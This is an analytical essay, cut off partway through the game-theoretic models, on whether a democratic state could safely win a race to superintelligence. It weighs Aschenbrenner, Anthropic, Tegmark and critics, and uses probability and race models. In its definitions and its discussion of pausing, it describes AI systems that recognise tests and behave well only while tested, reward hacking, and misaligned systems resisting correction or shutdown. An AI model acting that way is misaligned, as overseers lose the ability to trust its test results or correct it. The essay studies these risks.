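# Whether a Legitimate State Can Safely Win a Race to Aligned Superintelligence

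## The proposal and the conditions it depends on

Superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since about 2024, some strategists, company executives and officials in the United States have argued that a democratic country should build it before any authoritarian rival does, make sure it is safe, and use the resulting power to protect the rest of the world. The democratic country is nearly always the United States, sometimes with its allies, and the rival is nearly always China. Critics answer that the race itself could cause a war or a catastrophe that no country would survive.

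### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, is a nearer milestone than superintelligence. The step from one to the other may be short, because AI systems that can do AI research could help build successors that are even better at it. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that its early stages may already be visible in the work coding agents do for AI engineers. They also note the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

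An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals and respects the limits that its legitimate overseers intend, including when nobody is watching and in new situations. Developers cannot write such goals directly into a modern system, so they train it, partly by rewarding behaviour they like. The reward only approximates what they want, and a capable system may find an unintended way to collect it. The system may also behave well in training for reasons its developers never see, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. Testing helps less than one might hope because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

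Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. A misaligned superintelligence would have reason to resist correction even without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that has more resources and is not switched off. It could also harm people as a side effect of whatever it was doing. How likely this is remains in dispute.

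The lead is the time by which one side's best AI systems are ahead of a rival's, usually given in months. A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. A lead becomes a decisive advantage only under certain conditions, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two for the military case. The jump in capability has to be very fast, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere with it before the leader could benefit from it. The new systems also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can credibly threaten retaliation can still refuse demands. Some analysts doubt that this second condition would ever be met. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also describes an idea that matters to advocates, that past a certain point the leader could maintain or even widen its lead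 indefinitely.

### The proposal and its official echo

In the usual version of the proposal, the leading state first protects or widens its lead. It then uses part of that lead to make its systems safe, which it could hardly do if its rival were level with it. Once it has aligned superintelligence, it negotiates from a position of strength to set up an international safety regime that keeps anyone else from building a dangerous system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out this reasoning in June 2024. Advocates want the winner to be a legitimate state, meaning one with a justified claim to rule. In this debate, that usually means a state with fair elections, law that binds its rulers, and protected rights.

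A version of the idea reached Congress within months. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on the national security implications of economic relations with China. In November 2024 all twelve commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations. They marked ten as the most important, and the first of these was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

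The practical measures are more modest than the name suggests. The Commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", which would put them at the front of the queue as a national priority. But it defined AGI more ambitiously than usual, as systems that match or exceed humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most writers mean by superintelligence. The recommendation is only a plan for getting there first. It omits the other parts of a safe win, with no mention of alignment or loss of control and no account of what the United States should do with such a system once it has one.

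Writing a month after the Commission made its recommendation, Katzke and Futerman judged that the call for a superintelligence race had not yet much influenced military or industrial policy. Axios (2025) reported a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China, but Katzke and Futerman wrote that the dominant view in Washington was that the country should keep a general technological advantage, which it can do without racing to superintelligence. The Commission has continued to address the subject. Its 2025 report included, in a classified annex, a priority recommendation on the race in AI and other advanced technologies, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. A March 2026 research paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), still uses the 2024 definition of AGI. The AI proposals from the November 2026 report that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉*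 (2026) describes are narrower. They call for security assessments of Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in sensitive American uses, and for a test that exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to meet.

### Five conditions for a safe win

A safe win is the outcome in which a legitimate state gets superintelligence first, the system is aligned, no major war results, and power stays accountable. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

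1. Timing: the state gets there first, with time to spare.
2. Alignment: the systems are aligned, and the people in charge know it, before that time runs out.
3. Control: the state holds the systems, and no company, faction or thief does.
4. Peace: rivals neither start a war nor provoke fatal haste.
5. Legitimacy: the state uses its new power legitimately, at home and abroad.

Katzke and Futerman describe three successive barriers to winning: great-power war, loss of control, and the concentration of power inside the winning state. The list above covers the same barriers, but it treats how much time a government has and who actually holds the system as separate items because the government would have to manage each in its own right.

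To benefit from being first, a state needs a lead long enough to finish its safety work and then use its advantage. If it is twelve months ahead and spends nine of them on safety work, it has three left in which to use that advantage. If the safety work takes fifteen months, the state has to choose between deploying a system it does not trust and letting the rival catch up.

That choice explains why alignment has to include the government's knowledge that the system is aligned. Without that knowledge, the government might trust a misaligned system and lose control of it, or distrust an aligned one and hold it back until the lead is gone.

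Control depends partly on security, because an AI model is a file and anyone who copies it has it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter statement of Katzke and Futerman's argument, notes that the Manhattan Project leaked critical information to foreign powers despite wartime secrecy. Control also depends on insiders. If a company builds the system under contract, or a small group within the government runs it, the state as a whole may formally own superintelligence but have little say over it.

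Conflict can break out well before any state builds superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state could sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Aschenbrenner, as Rendall and colleagues read him, seems to assume that China would not launch a preventive war, and that the United States could afterwards intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. A rival that never attacks can still do harm by coming close enough in the race that the leader skips its safety work, or by skipping its own.

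The last condition on the list, legitimacy, may be settled by decisions made early. A system strong enough to overpower foreign militaries would also give its controllers an advantage over the courts, the legislature and the police at home. If the state has not set up checks on those controllers by the time the system works, nobody may be able to impose them.

### What the probabilities multiply to

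A simple calculation shows how the conditions combine. The numbers in it are an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that each condition has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it hold. Then, reading the upright bar as "given":

P(safe win) = P(timing) × P(alignment | timing) × P(control | timing, alignment) × P(peace | the first three) × P(legitimacy | the first four)

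= 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A planner who is fairly confident in each of the five conditions, giving each a probability of 0.8, should expect the whole plan to fail about two times in three. If each probability is 0.9, the plan's chance of success rises to 0.59. Even odds require about 0.87 for each. A single weak condition lowers the chance considerably, to about 0.16 if alignment is at 0.4 and the other four are at 0.8.

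Multiplying the figures is valid only because each one is the probability that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. The conditions are not independent, so someone who gave each of the five a probability of 0.8 without regard to the others could not multiply the figures. The chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It would be 0.8 if the conditions always held or failed together, as they might if one competent government were behind all of them, and 0 if no two ever failed together, because the five failures, at 0.2 each, would then cover every case.

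In practice, a step that helps with one condition can help or hurt the others. A larger lead gives more time for alignment work and relieves some of the pressure to cut corners, but it may also alarm a rival that expects it will soon be unable to resist. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a larger lead raises the alignment figure from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the peace figure from 0.8 to 0.7. The product falls from 0.33 to 0.32, so the larger lead brings no overall benefit. Secrecy, similarly, protects the system from thieves but shuts out the outside researchers who might find faults in it and the public bodies that are supposed to hold its owners to account.

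The alternatives also depend on several conditions, so a low product does not show that the proposal is a bad one. An agreed moratorium on developing superintelligence would need states to sign it, inspectors to be able to verify it, and the halt to last as long as the danger does. Multiplying an illustrative probability of 0.7 for each condition gives 0.34, which is no better than the figure for the race. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, since Rendall and colleagues, who favour cooperation, concede that algorithmic improvements are likely in the long run to let actors build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

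The comparison also depends on how each option might fail. If the race fails because the state doesn't get far enough ahead, two wary powers might end up with similar systems. If it fails because the system is misaligned, no one might be in control. If a moratorium fails because one party cheats, that party could gain the advantage with a system it may have developed secretly and hastily. A fair comparison of the race with its alternatives therefore has to consider both how likely each kind of failure is and how bad it would be.

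### Three versions of the proposal

People who say that the United States should win mean different things by "the United States", and the conditions bear differently on each.

The version closest to present practice leaves development to private firms under regulation, though how much regulation remains an open question. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on 29 September 2026. OpenAI had joined its competitor Anthropic in pledging to slow down, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes other pending proposals, from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, and warns that divided government makes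 the outcome uncertain. Several competing firms would spread power more widely than a single project. The obvious weakness of this version is control, because the state would control the winning system only if it had the legal authority and technical means to direct the firm that held it. The firms also race one another, so some of the haste would persist even if China made no progress.

A centralised national project would put all frontier AI development in the country into one organisation that the government runs or oversees. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines such a "US National Project", whose likely end state is a decisive strategic advantage, and rejects it as a strategy. The paper argues that, by default, the project would first automate AI research and then use the results to automate the development of other technologies. A single project would end the race between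 domestic firms, and one decision could pause all the work. It would also give whoever commands the project control over all of it, which makes legitimacy harder to achieve, and it would present rivals with a single, conspicuous threat. The Commission's recommendation falls between this version and the private one. It takes its name from a state project but relies on contracts with companies. ThePrint reported that the commissioner Jacob Helberg gave faster permits for data centres as an example of how a public-private partnership might speed up AI development.

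In the remaining version, a coalition of democracies builds superintelligence together and uses it to protect liberal democracy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that such a coalition should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Allies could contribute chips, energy and researchers, and an American president who wanted to misuse the system might first have to overcome opposition from other governments. Allies who pay for the data centres but cannot inspect or veto what runs in them add little protection. But giving more governments real access creates more places from which the system could leak and more parties to consult when time is short. China would still be outside the coalition, with the same reasons for alarm as if the United States acted alone.

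## The arguments for racing and against it

All three versions of the proposal draw on reasoning that Leopold Aschenbrenner set out in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei gave a more diplomatic version that October, and his company, Anthropic, published another in May 2026. The three texts differ on what winning would mean, and some objections that weaken Aschenbrenner's case barely apply to Anthropic's.

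### The case for a lead

Aschenbrenner begins with military power. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If each year brought ten years' worth of progress, a lead of two or three years would create a similar gap. He thinks such a gap would overcome even a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. If AI improves itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

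Aschenbrenner then argues that China could build superintelligence first. It can make adequate chips, it builds power stations faster than the United States does, and it can steal the algorithms it lacks. A dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, since an army and police force of obedient robots would never join a coup or a rebellion. Aschenbrenner writes that he prefers democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and so wants to keep institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes.

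Safety is another reason he wants a lead. He expects that developers may have to stop at critical moments, perhaps for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion (the fast phase of recursive self-improvement), or give a large share of their computing power to alignment research. A two-month lead would be too short for that, but a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead. On this view, anyone who fears misaligned AI should want the United States to be further ahead.

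Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty, at least for the early period. Under the arms control of the 1980s, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. But a side that cheated on a superintelligence treaty could win decisively if a few months' lead is enough, and both sides know it. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

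In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes what he calls an entente, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips to gain an advantage that might be only temporary. It would then combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting. Amodei hopes that the plan could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes Amodei's description of the entente and attacks it in *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

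Anthropic's *2028* (2026) compares two futures. In one, American models are one to two years ahead and pulling away. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them because it puts them to use faster. Anthropic argues that close competition would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It also objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line beyond which one side has won for good.

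Anthropic's recommendations follow from this view. It wants tighter export controls on chips, action against Chinese firms that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and more exports of American AI. These measures would mostly slow China down or spread American products, and none requires an American developer to cut corners on safety. Anthropic would profit from all three, which is a good reason to check its claims carefully, though they may still be true.

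### Whether anyone could win

Tegmark argues that the race to AGI is not an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, but a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. His reason is that he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In his view, most alignment work on language models trains them not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid that connects language models to memory, tools and other software, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids primitive.

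He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for aligning or controlling such a system. If a company claims to have a plan that it must keep secret, he will argue that it is lying, because even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner keeps control of its system. But a company could have an honest commercial reason for secrecy, since a method that makes a system reliable also makes it a better product. His main point, that it matters little which country builds the system if nobody knows how to control it, does not depend on the accusation.

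Tegmark acknowledges that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that AI could take over, but they predict that they will not lose control of it. The dispute is therefore about probabilities, and about how bad a loss of control would be compared with the alternative. Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example that favours it. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that regards both results as equally terrible will build, because building carries the lower risk.

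The answer changes if the two results are not equally terrible. Let Chinese domination have a cost of 1 and loss of control a cost of *k*, and suppose that China would run the same 10 per cent risk of losing control. Then:

Expected cost of building = 0.1*k*

Expected cost of holding back = 0.2 × (0.1*k* + 0.9) = 0.02*k* + 0.18

These are equal when *k* is 2.25. With these invented numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks losing control of superintelligence, which might mean human extinction, is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination by China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who held an extreme version of that view. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said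 it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The numerical example also favors the advocates of racing because it leaves out war and assumes that building first completely removes the threat from China.

Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI" at full speed under binding national safety standards. Tool AI is AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify its risks, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow.

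Medicines are a doubtful precedent, though, because laxer drug approval doesn't give a country a military advantage over its neighbours. If Aschenbrenner is right about the military stakes, a government might apply the standards to companies but exempt its own secret project. Tegmark can answer that no government wants a system it cannot control, but that would restrain only governments that share his view of how hard control is.

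### Whether a leader could spend its lead

If a leader could stop in time and use its lead to solve alignment, Tegmark's pessimism would matter much less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this possibility with a simple model from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. In it, a developer has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. It keeps the frontier there through risk evaluation, which tracks where the range and the frontier are, and capability restraint, which is the ability to hold the frontier back when it is about to leave the range.

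A developer that cannot stop gains little from learning that its system is unsafe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of such warnings, including tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden goals. Racing weakens restraint, so it also lowers the value of the research meant to make the race safe. Aschenbrenner would reply that this describes a close race, and that a healthy lead makes it possible to stop. Both sides therefore value the ability to stop, but they disagree about whether a country that raced to build a lead would use it to do so.

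Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object to the speed of a race. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. They should therefore expect to know less about safety at each level.

The advocates' best reply is that a month of alignment research with the help of AI systems that match the best human researchers might achieve more than a year with weaker ones. OpenAI once planned to build a human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align stronger systems. On this view, a country should move quickly through the early levels of AI capability and pause late. The pause would have to come when the systems were strong enough to help but still weak enough to control, and human researchers would have to be able to trust the systems' work.

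The leading government would find it easier to decide when to pause than when to resume. It could set a rule in advance, such as pausing once AI systems do a certain share of AI research, and would then only have to measure what the systems can do. To decide when to resume, it has to know whether the alignment work has succeeded, which is harder to establish because a system that recognises a test can behave well during it.

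Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its system is aligned. It runs a test that 95 per cent of aligned systems pass. If only 5 per cent of misaligned systems pass, a pass raises the government's confidence to about 98 per cent. If 60 per cent of misaligned systems pass, because they can tell they are being tested, a pass raises it only to about 79 per cent. Repeating the test would add little evidence, since a system that recognised the test once would probably do so again.

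The "spend the lead" argument still holds in a weaker form if the leader cannot tell when it is safe to continue. Six months of research may well make a system safer even if nobody can measure by how much, but it will not provide the "additional assurances" that Aschenbrenner wants from the delay. A government without a reliable test of safety will probably resume when it thinks its rival is about to catch up, regardless of how far the alignment work has progressed.

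The government also has to know how large its lead is, and theft could wipe it out without warning. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily penetrate American laboratories, and that a rival could get the recipe for a leading model in an hour's phone call. With a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took less care, reach superintelligence first. A country that paused after such a theft would be relying on a lead it no longer had, so he wants the laboratories secured before anything else.

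American companies also compete with one another. In Anthropic's favourable future, a small number of laboratories share the frontier, all of them American. A two-year lead over China does not belong to any one of them, so a company that paused for six months might lose its place to another American company. Using the national lead to slow down would require someone with the power to stop all of them at once. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies time to set rules, but the lead keeps growing in its scenario, which does not describe anyone slowing down.

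One pause may not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a more powerful successor could be misaligned even if the first AGI is safe. If each of four generations needed a six-month pause, the pauses would use up a two-year lead. Some of the necessary work is also political, and better AI does little to speed it up. A legislature needs time to deliberate about who may control such systems, and negotiating a settlement with China would also take time.

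The government also might not want to stop. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would see a safety regime as an important goal. The Trump administration says it seeks "global AI dominance", and they find that it has shown little concern for alignment. They add that it already cites the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate, although the United States is ahead. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Aschenbrenner's safety argument depends on politics at its most important step, because someone in authority has to choose to stop and lose time.

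### The self-defeat argument

Katzke and Futerman accept the advocates' assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that those assumptions count against racing. The first assumption is that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that has it. The second is that states know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that there would be no reason to race unless both assumptions were true.

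A state that understood all this would regard a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the project or steal from it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China has not noticed what superintelligence means. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States hides its progress. That is unlikely to work, because a rival can watch data centres, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
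- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

The last item on the list is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the comfortable lead he needs for safety also gives China the most reason to strike. He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he expects a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains a permanent lead. He intends his proposed deal to prevent such an attack, but it asks China to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that will soon be able to break it without consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible where a state cannot credibly commit not to use AGI for domination. Aschenbrenner does not explain how the United States could make that commitment.

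Katzke and Futerman's second danger is loss of control, which would be both worse and more likely if superintelligence gave its owners a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat every army in the world would be just as dangerous to its owners if they lost control of it. Such an advantage also requires a very fast jump in capability, which would leave little time to find out whether the old methods of control still work.

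This part of the argument proves less than the word "self-defeating" suggests. Katzke and Futerman explicitly take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that the risk is higher if superintelligence is decisive than if it isn't, but the higher risk could still be smaller than the risk of losing to China. A reader who thinks alignment will be fairly easy can accept every step and still want to race, as the paper's example of 10 and 20 per cent illustrates.

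The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is to democracy, because a coup would be much more likely to succeed if its leaders controlled a superintelligence. They think a superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. A secret race does not allow the time or public debate needed to design such a system.

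Aschenbrenner shares this fear, writing that it will be hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to use such power to crush dissent. He hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the Constitution's Framers. But the Framers relied on dividing power, which his plan would concentrate. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also writes that it is deeply unclear whether existing political systems are mature enough for what is coming.

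Advocates of racing can still argue that an American victory might lead to despotism, whereas a victory for the Chinese Communist Party would be despotic from the start. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks it makes no difference who wins, but it does not address Katzke and Futerman's recommendation that neither country build the system for now.

### If the advantage is large but not decisive

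Much of the self-defeat argument depends on the lead being "decisive", and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone would get that far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. A country on level 30 might dominate one on level 15 but not one on level 29. Staying far ahead is hard because a follower can copy the leader's model, steal it or sabotage the project. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

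The Gulf War does not prove Aschenbrenner right, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition's better weapons were already built and in the hands of trained soldiers. A two-year lead in AI might produce 20 years' worth of designs but not 20 years' worth of hardware. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could build the hardware and that superhuman hacking would not need factories. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, though nobody can test his view or Aschenbrenner's yet.

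If the advantage turns out to be large but not decisive, most of the contradiction that Katzke and Futerman describe disappears. Both countries could tolerate being behind, so China would have less reason to start a war and the United States would have less reason to hurry. The race would then be an ordinary strategic competition, in which a lead has both benefits and drawbacks.

Anthropic's case fits this middle ground. Anthropic describes harms from cyberattacks, automated repression and authoritarian influence over the world's rules for AI, none of which requires the ability to disarm a nuclear power. It cites its own model Mythos Preview, which can find and chain software vulnerabilities without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to it. Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence, but not an American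 lead of this kind.

Even so, some of their worries carry over. A rival has to act on what it believes, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities, unlike planes or missiles, are very hard to count. China might therefore be unable to tell whether a large and growing American lead would ever become decisive. The danger to democracy does not depend on defeating China, because an advantage too small to disarm a nuclear power might be more than enough to overpower a legislature.

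Loss of control is also possible without a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a gradual version, in which each AI system does what its users intend but competition drives people to hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. They also describe a series of disruptions that weaken one institution after another until society cannot recover. Aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent either outcome.

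Anthropic's claim that a large lead helps negotiations should also be tested against this middle case. Such a lead gives the United States something to trade, and a China that feared falling further behind might make concessions for access to American technology. But if the two countries agreed to limit AI development while the United States was two years ahead, China would have to accept staying two years behind. The United States would also have less reason to accept limits on itself. Anthropic offers no example of talks that went better because the gap was wide. Its claim is more plausible for exchanges on safety research, where the weaker side gives up little, than for limits on capability.

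### If the rival races regardless

Katzke and Futerman describe the contest as a trust dilemma, in which the United States and China both prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. This implies that restraint is no longer America's best response if China is going to race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race. They call the case unrealistic, because no country is bound to race and each can influence what the other does.

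Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that the talk of national security in *Situational Awareness* helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe.

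Some of the evidence for this view is dated. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed signs that no race was under way, including modest government investment, the movement of talent between countries and the number of leading models that anyone could download. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, and that Beijing had put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Ordinary commercial and industrial policy would explain both, so neither shows that China is aiming at superintelligence.

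Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to take notice when AI begins to replace software engineers and earn enormous revenues, so his reply does not depend on what China is doing now. If he is right, American rhetoric matters less than the critics think, because American commercial success could set off a race even if the United States stopped talking about one.

The earlier example shows how much depends on this point. If China is certain to build superintelligence, the expected cost of holding back rises to 0.1*k* + 0.9. If the United States could build first at its original 10 per cent risk, at a cost of 0.1*k*, it should do so however bad a loss of control would be. But a head-to-head race is unlikely to be that safe or that certain. Suppose that racing doubles the risk of losing control to 20 per cent, whoever wins, and that the United States still has a 30 per cent chance of coming second.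 Then:

Expected cost of racing = 0.2*k* + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.2*k* + 0.24

Racing is now the better choice only if *k* is below 6.6. Advocates can meet this threshold much more easily than 2.25, but someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as Chinese domination would still choose not to race.

The result depends heavily on how careful China would be on its own. If its risk of losing control were 20 per cent even without American pressure, racing would be better for any value of *k*, since holding back would no longer make the world safer. Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers take less care, reporting that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests,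 compared with 8 per cent for American models. But these figures measure openness and resistance to misuse, and are weak evidence of whether China would lose control of a superintelligence.

A state that holds back can still develop AI without making speed its main aim, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that it could meanwhile try to deter its rival or bargain with it. Aschenbrenner, however, argues that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too rewarding. Katzke and Futerman answer that inspection would not have to be perfect, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are hard to hide, although they accept that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change that. They also argue that a rational state would have little reason to cheat, because a secret project would expose it to the same dangers of war and loss of control.

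That last argument works only if both governments believe in the dangers. A leader whose engineers have persuaded him that they can control superintelligence would expect to gain from it, despite the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, and he might well cheat. His rival would therefore have to judge what the engineers had told him as well as what he had built.

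## Game-theoretic models of a race

Whether a state should hold back depends on what its rival will do, and the rival faces the same problem. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A game theorist lists each player's options, assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and people who call the AI race a trap usually mean an equilibrium of this kind.

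### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI turns out well. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

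A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while skill can differ by up to ten points. If μ is 0.5, dropping every precaution outweighs any difference in skill, which can be at most half a point.

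Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

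ε × *se*/μ = ε/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

Every team takes full precautions if μ, the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race, is at least *en*, the teams' enmity multiplied by the number of teams. When μ = 1 and enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

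The result changes when the teams know one another's capabilities. If the best team leads the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety at least Δ lower, for a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore deter it only by choosing a safety level no higher than Δ/*e*, which is zero when the two teams are equally capable.

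More knowledge can make the race more dangerous. In the model, with two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Teams are always safest when they know no capabilities at all, but if enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only their own.

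The formula Δ/*e* gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead allows greater safety, because the leader's precautions rise in proportion to its lead. It also implies that halving the enmity increases precautions as much as doubling the lead. A government that thought a disaster ten times as bad as Chinese domination would have an *e* of 0.1. If its rival had the same *e*, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for the leader to take every precaution. The model does not cover teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed.

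### When a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma

In their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simpler game in which the loss from catastrophe is a separate number. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* for the risk of catastrophe.

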